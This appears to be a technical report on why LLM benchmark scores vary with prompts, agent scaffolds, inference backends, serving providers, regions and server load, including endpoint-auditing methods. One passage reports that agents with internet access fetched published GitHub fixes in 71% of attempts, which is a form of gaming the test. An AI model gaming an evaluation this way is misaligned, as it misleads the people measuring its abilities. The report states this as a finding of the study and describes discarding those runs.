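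Other tests also found small changes in average scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that paraphrasing changed the mean accuracy of seven older models by less than three points. It also measured how often a model answered every paraphrase of a question correctly. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and got scores between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond. That benchmark has 198 questions, so the margin of error is about ±6 points, and repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much.

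The accuracy of small models can still vary widely with the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports spreads ranging from 3 to 92 points for ten models with at most 7.6 billion parameters on one task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. A spread of 92 points means that the worst prompt scored 8% or less, while guessing would score about 50%, so here too the grader may account for part of the spread.

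Hua and colleagues therefore seem right about averages. When a capable model has room to reason and the grader reads its replies properly, rewording the instructions usually changes the mean score by no more than a few points. Their claim that sensitivity is mostly an artefact is less well supported, because individual answers still change and typos still hurt performance. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in the strongest models of late 2026 is unknown.

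### Tools and agent scaffolds

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. The software around the model is called a scaffold, or harness. It supplies the instructions and tools, returns the result of each action and shortens the history when it gets too long. The instructions, tools, results and history all become part of the prompt at every step.

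Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from the harder SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product.

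Comparisons like these often rest on single runs, but an agent's score can change between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched scaffolds and when they reran the same one. On a set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

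The exceptions were large and did not all favor the same scaffold. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. But it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A team that chose its scaffold using one of these models could put the other at a serious disadvantage. Access to tools can also change what a test measures. In early runs with internet access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded them and blocked the connection.

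In most of the recent evidence, the scaffold has a modest average effect on results. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), it explained 0.3% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task, although one model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two. Across the benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. Model rankings are less stable. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a measure of how similar the rankings were across scaffolds ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific code. Small tests can also exaggerate the scaffold's effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a 27-point difference between scaffolds for GPT-4o, but that was four of 15 tasks,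 and chance variation between runs was around two tasks.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, is an exception to the modest averages. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's operator, ARC Prize, compares a standard setup with one adapted to OpenAI's memory features. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write from one step to the next. The adapted setup preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard run ($19,000 against $26,000). The adapted results suggest that the model mainly needed to keep the reasoning it had already done, whereas an evaluator who used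 only the standard setup would conclude that it needs a lot of reasoning to play well.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard score compares models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapted score is a better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's memory features, provided that rival models are also tested with their own.

### Mean, worst case and best prompt

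An evaluator who has tested several prompts can report each model's mean score over all the prompts, its lowest score (the worst case), or its highest score (the best-prompt score), which different models may reach with different prompts. In this invented example, which model ranks first depends on which of these scores the evaluator reports.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Worst case | Best prompt |
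|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 85% | 62% | 69% | 77% | 62% | 92% |
| B | 81% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 79% | 84% |

A scores higher on its best prompt, but B has the higher mean and worst-case scores. A benchmark with one fixed prompt would favour A if it used prompt 1 or 2, and B if it used prompt 3 or 4. Mizrahi and colleagues found much wider gaps between best and average scores in practice. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest best-prompt scores, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across prompts.

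The best-prompt score suits a company that writes one template for its product and can rewrite it for whichever model it buys, as with the support-ticket classifier. The search must be equally thorough for every model, or it will again favour one of them. Mizrahi and colleagues also advise confirming the winning prompt on new questions, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tests each on its own sample of 100 questions, the highest score will average about 87%.

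Users of a general chat service write their own instructions, so the mean is the natural estimate of overall success, as long as the test prompts resemble what users write. Model developers can also report the mean, since they don't know which prompts their customers will choose.

The worst case matters more when a bad result for a few users would be serious, or when people will edit the prompt without testing it again. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, about 45 points below its score with the best. Adding prompts can lower the minimum but never raise it, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if they come from the same set of prompts. Polo and colleagues instead suggest the 5% quantile, which about 95% of prompts reach or exceed, as a measure for consumers with no experience of writing prompts.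 Evaluators should read some of the replies behind any very low score before publishing it, since a single template whose replies the grader can't parse can set the worst case.

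## Why the same model scores differently on different providers

Even when an evaluator fixes every word of a prompt, the provider's software adds text around it, fills in settings that the evaluator left open, and processes the reply before sending it back. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters (weights) and serve them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1.

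*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) treats each product version and each set of decoding settings as a separate endpoint, even when one provider sells them under the same model name.

### From the request to the reply

The evaluator's program sends a list of messages, each labeled as system, user or assistant, along with descriptions of any tools the model may use. The provider turns this list into one continuous text using a chat template, a small script that comes with the model and inserts markers where each turn begins and ends. The model learned from conversations in this format, so a missing marker can lead it to continue the user's message instead of answering it. The provider's software then splits the text into tokens and may add a beginning-of-sequence token at the front. Some providers also add their own system prompt.

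The context limit is the maximum number of tokens in the prompt and reply combined, and many providers also cap the length of the reply. A reasoning model that reaches either limit may stop before answering. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond questions, more than several providers allowed.

The scores a model gives possible next tokens depend slightly on the numerical precision and on the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU). Sampling settings can also differ, because the provider's default temperature applies when the request doesn't specify one, and some endpoints ignore the temperature even when it does.

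To call a tool, a model writes the tool's name and inputs as text between special markers. The provider's tool-call parser converts this text into structured data for the customer's program, and if the parser can't read it, the call is lost. Some providers also add safety layers, which can block a request or a reply. A benchmark's grader will usually mark the resulting refusal or empty message as a wrong answer.

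### How one token changes an answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Between 2,048 and 4,096, the 16-bit format FP16 can represent only the even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which is rounded back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice has no effect. But adding the two 1s first and then adding their sum to 2,048 gives 2,050. A model does billions of such operations for every token, and each backend arranges them in whatever order runs fastest.

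Differences between backends usually change token scores only slightly, but like a small edit to the prompt, they can decide between two nearly tied tokens. Suppose one backend gives "so" a probability of 30.1% and "but" 30.0%, and another gives the reverse. At temperature zero, the software picks the more likely token, so one reply continues with "so" and the other with "but". Each later token is then based on different text, so the replies can diverge further and reach different conclusions.

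Two backends are more likely to produce different replies when the replies are long. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of differing between the backends, about 10% of 100-token replies and 99% of 5,000-token replies would differ. Many of the differing replies would still reach the same answer.

### Five backends compared

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the backend alone can change a score. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on one type of GPU. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They used 16-bit weights throughout, applied the chat template themselves, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. The benchmarks were GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, a set of short factual questions and a set of programming problems.

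These are the GSM8K scores for three of the models:

| Backend | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 84.2% | 90.8% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 83.9% | 90.5% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 84.2% | 90.5% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 84.2% | 90.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 74.3% | 90.8% |

The DeepSeek model's spread of 16.6 points was the largest in the study. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median spread was 3.3 points, and the only two spreads above 10 points came from Ollama on GSM8K. Repeating the test on one backend would not have revealed the problem, because most configurations gave identical scores in all twelve runs.

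With the DeepSeek model, Ollama and transformers gave different final answers to 27.4% of the GSM8K questions, although their accuracy differed by only 16.6 points. Accuracy shows only the net change. Let *a* be the share of questions that only transformers got right, *b* the share that only Ollama got right, and *d* the share where both gave wrong but different answers. Then

difference in accuracy = *a* − *b* = 16.6

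disagreement = *a* + *b* + *d* = 27.4

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 2*b* + *d* = 10.8. So Ollama may have got as many as 5.4% of the questions right that transformers got wrong, while getting many more wrong that transformers got right. If *a* and *b* are equal, the score doesn't change, however large they are, so switching backends can change answers without changing the score, just as rewording a prompt can.

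Rankings were more stable. In 19 of the 20 combinations of backend and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as under transformers, mainly because most of their scores were far apart. The exception was GPQA-Diamond on LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model beat Qwen3 4B by one question, 71 to 70.

However, this stability depends on running every model on the same backend. Llama 3.1 8B beat the DeepSeek model on GSM8K on all six backends, yet Llama's score on Ollama (74.3%) is below DeepSeek's on transformers (78.5%). Someone comparing scores from two papers could easily mix backends this way without knowing it. Pape and colleagues used an LLM to search more than 35,000 conference papers and found 9,018 that ran open models locally. A quarter of these offered no code, and only 36% of those without code named the backend. Of the papers with a GitHub repository, 63% included a file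 listing the required software, though these files don't always specify versions.

### Wrong defaults and rounding

Two of Ollama's defaults explain much of its deficit. One put a beginning-of-sequence token in front of prompts that Pape and colleagues had already formatted. Removing the token raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.3 points for Llama and 7.4 for the DeepSeek model. LMDeploy also added the token for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the score from 73.5% to 78.2%, level with most other backends. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use this token.

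Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This is poorly suited to mathematics, where a model has to repeat the same numbers from one step to the next. Switching the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7. Pape and colleagues report the effect of each fix separately. For the DeepSeek model, the two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they probably overlap.

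The effects of rounding were smaller and had no consistent direction. Many backends use prefix caching, which reuses saved calculations when prompts begin with the same text and can change the order of additions. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points on Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 on llama.cpp. When two tokens had equal scores, LMDeploy picked one arbitrarily, while the reference always picked the one with the lower ID. Making LMDeploy follow the same rule lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 3.5 points and put Qwen3 4B back ahead of it, which removed the study's only ranking reversal.

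Chance could produce spreads this large even if all backends were equally good. Suppose rounding decides 40 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions like a coin toss. Each backend's score would then have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best of six backends would beat the worst by about four points on average. Qwen3 4B's actual spread was 4.1 points. Consistent with this, Pape and colleagues found no backend that was best across models and tasks.

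The large gaps persisted at a temperature of 0.7 and on a different type of GPU. Backends also differed by up to 8.9 points in how often harmful requests got past the DeepSeek model's safety training, so a safety result from one backend may not hold on another. None of the models had more than 30 billion parameters, so the size of these effects in the largest models is unknown. A live service also processes many requests together, which further changes the arithmetic.

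### Tool calls on live services

After receiving many complaints about how Kimi K2 handled tools at other providers, Moonshot AI, the model's developer, released a public test called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API.

The first measure is whether the model calls a tool in the same cases. Precision is the share of the provider's tool calls where the official API also called a tool, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the provider matched. The F1 score combines them:

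F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls whose inputs have the required structure. An F1 score of 100% isn't a realistic target, because the model's choices are partly random. When Moonshot compared repeated runs of its own API for the version called K2-0905, F1 averaged 84%, so it accepts anything above 80%. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

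| Service running K2-0905 | F1 | Tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | above 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM (open software) | above 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | above 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

The two measures detect different faults. Groq's tool calls always had the right structure, but Groq often differed from Moonshot's API on when to call a tool. Together called tools in similar cases to Moonshot's API, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. In a separate test of the K2 Thinking model, the provider Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 from Moonshot's API.

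vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces such failures to their causes. In the first attempt, K2-0905 on vLLM produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's API. vLLM was discarding a setting that tells the chat template to open the assistant's turn, so the model often just continued the conversation in plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as code. Finally, the parser threw away usable tool calls if the tool's ID was in a slightly different format.

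After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The F1 score was 83.6%, roughly what Moonshot's API scores against itself, so the model was now calling tools in the right cases. Some of the 318 remaining faulty calls were to tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to tokens that fit the available tools, but vLLM had no equivalent. Several commercial providers had schema accuracies of 72% to 73%, close to those of vLLM and SGLang, which suggests that they were running similar software without such a component.

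The official API's 100% schema accuracy therefore depends on Moonshot's whole service, not just the weights. Moonshot also competes with the providers it tests, and its test counts the official API's choices as correct by definition. A provider with a low F1 score makes different choices from Moonshot's, but they aren't necessarily worse for the user.

Moonshot AI later extended the test. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model, attributes many user-reported benchmark anomalies to wrong decoding settings. The new version first checks that a provider enforces the right settings, then tests image input, tool calls, coding and long mathematical answers, since short benchmarks can hide damage from reduced precision. A full run took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which is a lot for a customer who only wants to choose a provider.

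### Reasoning settings, token limits and errors

In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition 32 times at each of 11 providers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports median scores of 93.3% for six providers, 83.3% for Amazon, 80.0% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI. The competition has 30 problems, so a provider at 90.0% was only one problem behind those six.

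A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure scored low because its old version of vLLM always used medium reasoning effort. The evaluators had requested high, which lets the model think for longer. After the fix, Azure scored 93.3%. Groq also rose to 93.3%, from 86.7%, while Amazon fell to 80.0%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score.

Epoch AI later found a similar fault at Amazon. When it sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers, gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the effort setting did not arrive correctly. This fault may not have lowered Amazon's score in August. An evaluator can check for it by running a few questions at low and high effort and comparing reply lengths.

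Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond and considers the provider the biggest source of variation in benchmark results. Some providers returned empty or truncated replies, others cut replies off below their advertised limit, and many rejected requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored any that still failed as wrong, so its scores reflect both answer quality and availability. Providers also did noticeably worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem because interest in a model's scores is greatest just after its release.

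Scores can also depend on the interface used to access the model. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common OpenAI-style one on tau-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations.

Li and colleagues studied speed, price and technical compatibility, using data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests between providers. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own, but speeds varied widely. Some providers were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests, and others on nearly 5%. On average, 12.2 of the 18 providers supported the OpenAI-style interface for a given model, and only 3.6 supported the Anthropic-style one. Some endpoints returned a success code with an empty reply or an error message. A test program that relies on the code would grade these failures as wrong answers.

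In the study, routing about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests to cheaper providers cut their cost by 37.8%, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan. The study didn't check whether the answers were as good or whether each endpoint ran the advertised model. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing saves money.

### What providers can fix

Most of the large gaps with a known cause came from mistakes, such as a wrong template, reasoning setting or parser. Providers can correct these without a trade-off. Evaluators can avoid some of these mistakes by setting the temperature and penalties in every request, provided the endpoint applies them.

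Other differences are business decisions. A provider may set a lower token limit, add its own system prompt, or quantise the model, which means reducing the precision of its weights, for example from 16 bits to 4. It could reverse these decisions, but at a cost. The original may itself be quantised. The model card for *Kimi K2.6* shows that Moonshot AI releases the model with 4-bit weights, so a provider serving it at 4 bits is following the original. Other quantised models don't work at all, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) investigates such files in public collections. *Token Arena* found that endpoints with 8-bit weights lost accuracy on mathematics, but its figures don't reliably show how much, because its abstract gives the largest accuracy gap between endpoints of the same model as 12.5 points, while the scores in its results table imply 9.5.

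Rounding differences remain even when two providers have the same setup otherwise, because they come from the same techniques that make a service fast. In tests by Pape and colleagues, Qwen3 30B produced 12 tokens per second with transformers and 137 with SGLang. They recommend that backend developers offer a slower, fully repeatable mode for scientific work. This would help evaluators find faults and compare models, but customers would still use the fast mode, so scores from the slow mode would be slightly less representative of the service they get.

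### Testing which model an endpoint serves

Customers usually can't see whether a provider has quantised a model or replaced it with a cheaper one. A benchmark score may not reveal the change, since two different models can get the same score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the models' replies instead. The auditor collects one sample of replies from the endpoint and another from a trusted copy of the model, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both could have come from the same source.

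The test needs a measure of how different the two samples are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token or character. If *m* is the average count, the distance between the samples is

D = *m*(trusted, trusted) + *m*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *m*(trusted, endpoint)

Suppose that two replies from the trusted copy match in 20 positions on average, and so do two replies from the endpoint. If a trusted reply and an endpoint reply also match in 20 on average, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If they match in only 15, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. To test whether chance could explain this difference, the auditor can pool all the replies and repeatedly split them at random into two groups, recalculating D each time. If the real D is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

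With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected known changes such as quantisation and watermarking 77.4% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and for one model, Perplexity's replies differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together's endpoints passed even though the company disclosed that it used quantisation, so a pass doesn't prove that the weights are unaltered. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together.

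A failed test doesn't show that an endpoint is worse. On a programming benchmark, differences in D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. An endpoint can also fail because it ignores the requested temperature, which changes how varied the replies are without changing the weights.

Later tests are designed to use fewer requests or detect subtler changes. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, takes one reply per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks where the endpoint's reply ranks among them. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely. Some prompts also make changes easier to detect. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a prompt that allowed many different replies distinguished a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model from the 16-bit original,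 while a prompt with more predictable replies hardly did.

Honest providers complicate all such tests, because they too use different temperatures, penalties and system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore ask whether the replies fit any legitimate way of serving the model. They run each reply through a local copy of the model and measure how improbable its tokens are:

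*z* = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual temperature shifts *z* for all the replies together, so the method first finds the temperature that best centres the batch. It then counts the replies whose *z* is still above 3, which tends to catch occasional replies from another model. The auditor compares this count with the real model's counts under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

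On 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, *API-TAIL* raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When another model answered 10% of the requests, it detected the substitution from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, when made to allow for the same range of honest configurations, never detected the main substitutes. But *API-TAIL* almost always missed one deployment of the previous Qwen release when replies were long, and it nearly always passed endpoints with 4-bit weights when replies were short. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. If it had not allowed for penalties, it would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short replies.

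These comparisons with a trusted copy require access to the weights, so outsiders can't run them on closed models. Providers can offer stronger evidence themselves. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a provider supply cryptographic evidence of correct computation for a small, selected share of requests. This reduced throughput by less than 1% in the paper's experiments, but it works only if the provider agrees to take part.

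## Regions, time of day and server load

Service varies even for a customer who uses one model from one provider. The provider runs the model in several regions, on machines that many customers share, and changes the software from time to time. These factors affect speed and error rates, but there is much less evidence on whether they affect the quality of the answers.

### What changes with the region

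A request from London takes longer to reach a data centre in Mumbai than one in London. Once it arrives, it may have to wait for a free GPU. Regions differ in how many GPUs they have, which types they have, and how many customers want to use them.

Regions also differ in which models and features they offer. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) reports that Amazon's model service, Bedrock, operates in 30 regions, but only three supported Claude Opus 4.1, while the smaller Claude Haiku was much more widely available. On Azure, new models and features go first to "global" deployments, according to Microsoft's documentation page *Deployment types*. A test in one region may therefore cover a model or feature that customers elsewhere can't use yet.

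A cloud provider may process a request outside the region the customer chose. Microsoft may process requests to a global deployment in any Azure region, and requests to a "data zone" deployment anywhere within a zone such as the EU. Even with a regional deployment, Microsoft may move requests between regions in the same geography, according to Microsoft wording quoted by the Japanese website Timewell. An evaluator who tests a global deployment is measuring a mixture of regions, and Microsoft can change that mixture without notice.

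Local accidents can also affect cloud services. Li and Du (2026), in *HACO*, cite damage to submarine cables in the Red Sea and overheating at Azure's West Europe region as recent examples.

### Measurements of speed

In *Patterns in the Chaos*, an older study of ordinary cloud computing, Leitner and Cito (2014) ran benchmarks on four companies' virtual machines six times a day for a month and found no clear effect of the time of day or the day of the week. Region can also make little difference. In *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?* (2025), a data-processing program ran only about 4% faster in Amazon's Frankfurt region than in Virginia.

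LLM services depend on scarcer hardware, and their speed varies more. Martin and Dogar sent very short prompts from seven regions to Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock in six regions, 40 times every 15 minutes for three days. They ran this test in August 2025 and again in January 2026, and collected more than 900,000 measurements of time to first token.

The median delay mostly followed distance, and was lowest when the model was in the customer's own region. The p95 delay did not follow distance, because London, Virginia and Oregon had much longer delays among their slowest requests, even for customers in the same region. Customers in those three regions got their lowest p95 by sending requests to another continent. London was slower during its own daytime, but Oregon had no such daily cycle.

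Martin and Dogar think queues are the most likely cause of the delays. In the second round they timed how long it took to open a network connection, and this stayed steady while the time to the first token jumped. They couldn't see inside Bedrock, so this explanation is an inference. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) is consistent with it, since the latency of five models varied regardless of which of three American locations sent the requests.

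A busy service can also reject requests. Martin and Dogar report that Amazon's documentation warns that Bedrock may restrict requests at peak times and suggests using other regions. An evaluator who tests at night will miss the queues and the rejected requests.

### How far to trust a p95

A run of 60 requests, as in Maiorano's retrieval tests, contains on average three that take longer than the service's true p95, but it can easily contain one or six. The probability that it contains none is 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%.

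The same reasoning gives a confidence interval that works for any distribution of latencies, as long as the requests are independent. In 95% of runs of 60, the true p95 lies between the ninth-slowest request and the slowest. The upper end is the slowest request, so a single unusual delay can set it. With 1,000 requests, the interval runs from about the 64th-slowest to the 37th-slowest, and one such delay has little effect. Maiorano's results show how imprecise small runs are. In one configuration, the p95 of gpt-4.1-mini averaged 4.2 seconds over three samples, with a standard deviation of 1.0 second.

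Requests sent within a few minutes of each other are not independent, because they wait in the same queue. A thousand requests sent at noon on Tuesday give a precise p95 latency only for that time.

Timeouts and retries can distort the result far more than sampling error. Suppose 94 of 100 requests take 2 seconds and the other six would take 40, so the true p95 is 40 seconds. If the test program gives up on any request after 30 seconds, the p95 it reports depends on how it handles the six requests that timed out.

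| Treatment of the six slow requests | Reported p95 |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 2 s |
| Record each as 30 s | 30 s |
| Retry, succeed in 2 s, time only the second attempt | 2 s |
| Retry, succeed in 2 s, time from the first attempt | 32 s |

The last figure is what customers would experience if the product used the same retry rule.

A program that waits for each reply before sending the next request sends fewer requests when the server is slow, so its results underrepresent slow periods. Real customers don't wait for one another, so their requests keep arriving during those periods. Sending test requests on a fixed schedule avoids this bias.

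### Answer quality by region and hour

Few controlled studies compare answer quality between regions. For *Token Arena*, Gao and colleagues send speed tests from the eastern US, central Europe and Singapore, but their headline figures use only the US location, and they don't compare accuracy by region. The model may also run in a different region from the one where the request starts.

A difference in answer quality between regions would more plausibly come from different chips, or from a region still running older software, than from distance. Distance alone shouldn't affect the answer, because the same text arrives however far it has travelled.

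Time of day has had more attention. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same physics problem to a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. They kept the prompt and settings fixed, with the temperature at 1. The 6,930 answers scored 63% on average, with no upward or downward trend. But the researchers found daily and weekly cycles that together accounted for 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages, with 14 points between the highest and lowest values.

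They suggest server load as a possible cause, since a provider might switch to a compressed model at busy times, but they didn't test this. Anthropic has denied doing anything like this with its own models, but that denial doesn't cover GPT-4o, which is an OpenAI model.

The cycles passed a significance test based on shuffled data, but chance can explain nearly all the variation between time points in the published figures. The six cycles have a combined variance of about 0.00139, on a scale where a perfect score is 1. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10 = 0.0068 even if time had no effect. The analysis may therefore have picked cycles out of noise. A repeat with a few hundred answers at each time, on more than one problem, would be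 much more convincing. Tschisgale and Wulff are still right that researchers shouldn't assume a service is constant merely because they kept the settings constant.

### How load changes an answer at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the same prompt should always produce the same reply, but on most services it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that the calculations behind an LLM's reply don't normally depend on which GPU core finishes first, and that a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will repeat its output exactly. It rejects the common explanation that cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers and therefore the rounding.

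A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch to use the GPU efficiently, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. With a large batch, each core can work through a complete sum on its own. With a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, and, as with a change of backend, the rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Other customers' requests affect the calculation only through the amount of text they add to the batch.

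To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The batch-invariant kernels are slower, however. A test job on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions.

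Queens is part of New York City, so a grader would have marked both birthplaces correct. The experiment measured changes in wording and didn't score the replies. Nothing about batching favours wrong answers at busy times, so it should make scores vary more from run to run without lowering the average, unless the software has a fault that appears only at certain batch sizes.

### A preregistered test of stability

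In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to test whether an LLM can tell from the first steps of a solution whether the final answer will be right, but this scatter stopped the main study. Before starting, they had set stability thresholds for the judging model and committed to keeping them. The model missed two of them.

In the first check, the model estimated how likely each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was to be correct, then repeated the estimates in the same session. The median correlation between the two rankings of the solutions was 0.40, below the required minimum of 0.90. The service caused only part of the shortfall. In 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. Repeating a question typically moved an estimate by 0.007, far more than the typical gap between the closest two estimates,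 which was less than a billionth.

The second check is more informative about the service. The researchers had the model rank ten solutions in each of 100 requests, then sent identical requests a day later. The check required at least 99 rankings to match, and 78 did. This standard was strict because ten solutions form 45 pairs, and a single swapped pair made the whole ranking count as a mismatch. The top choice was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of the pairs kept their order.

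To test whether overnight changes to the model explained the differences in rankings, Zhu and Zhang repeated the 100 requests five times on each of two days. Rankings from the same day matched in 80.5% of cases (the median over pairs of runs), and rankings from different days matched in 80.0%. Over five further days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. Rankings therefore varied almost as much within a day as between days. Same-day agreement ranged from 78.0% on the worst day to 82.5% on the best.

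The same test on four providers' models gave medians of 74% for Mistral, 78% for Qwen, 85% for OpenAI and 88% for DeepSeek. With each reply, OpenAI returns a code called a "system fingerprint" that identifies the configuration. The fingerprint took 19 values in one day, and replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

Finally, they ran an open model on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. When the server was quiet, 1.28% of valid rankings differed between runs. With eight other concurrent streams of requests, 10.75% differed, which is 8.4 times the quiet rate and in the same range as the commercial services.

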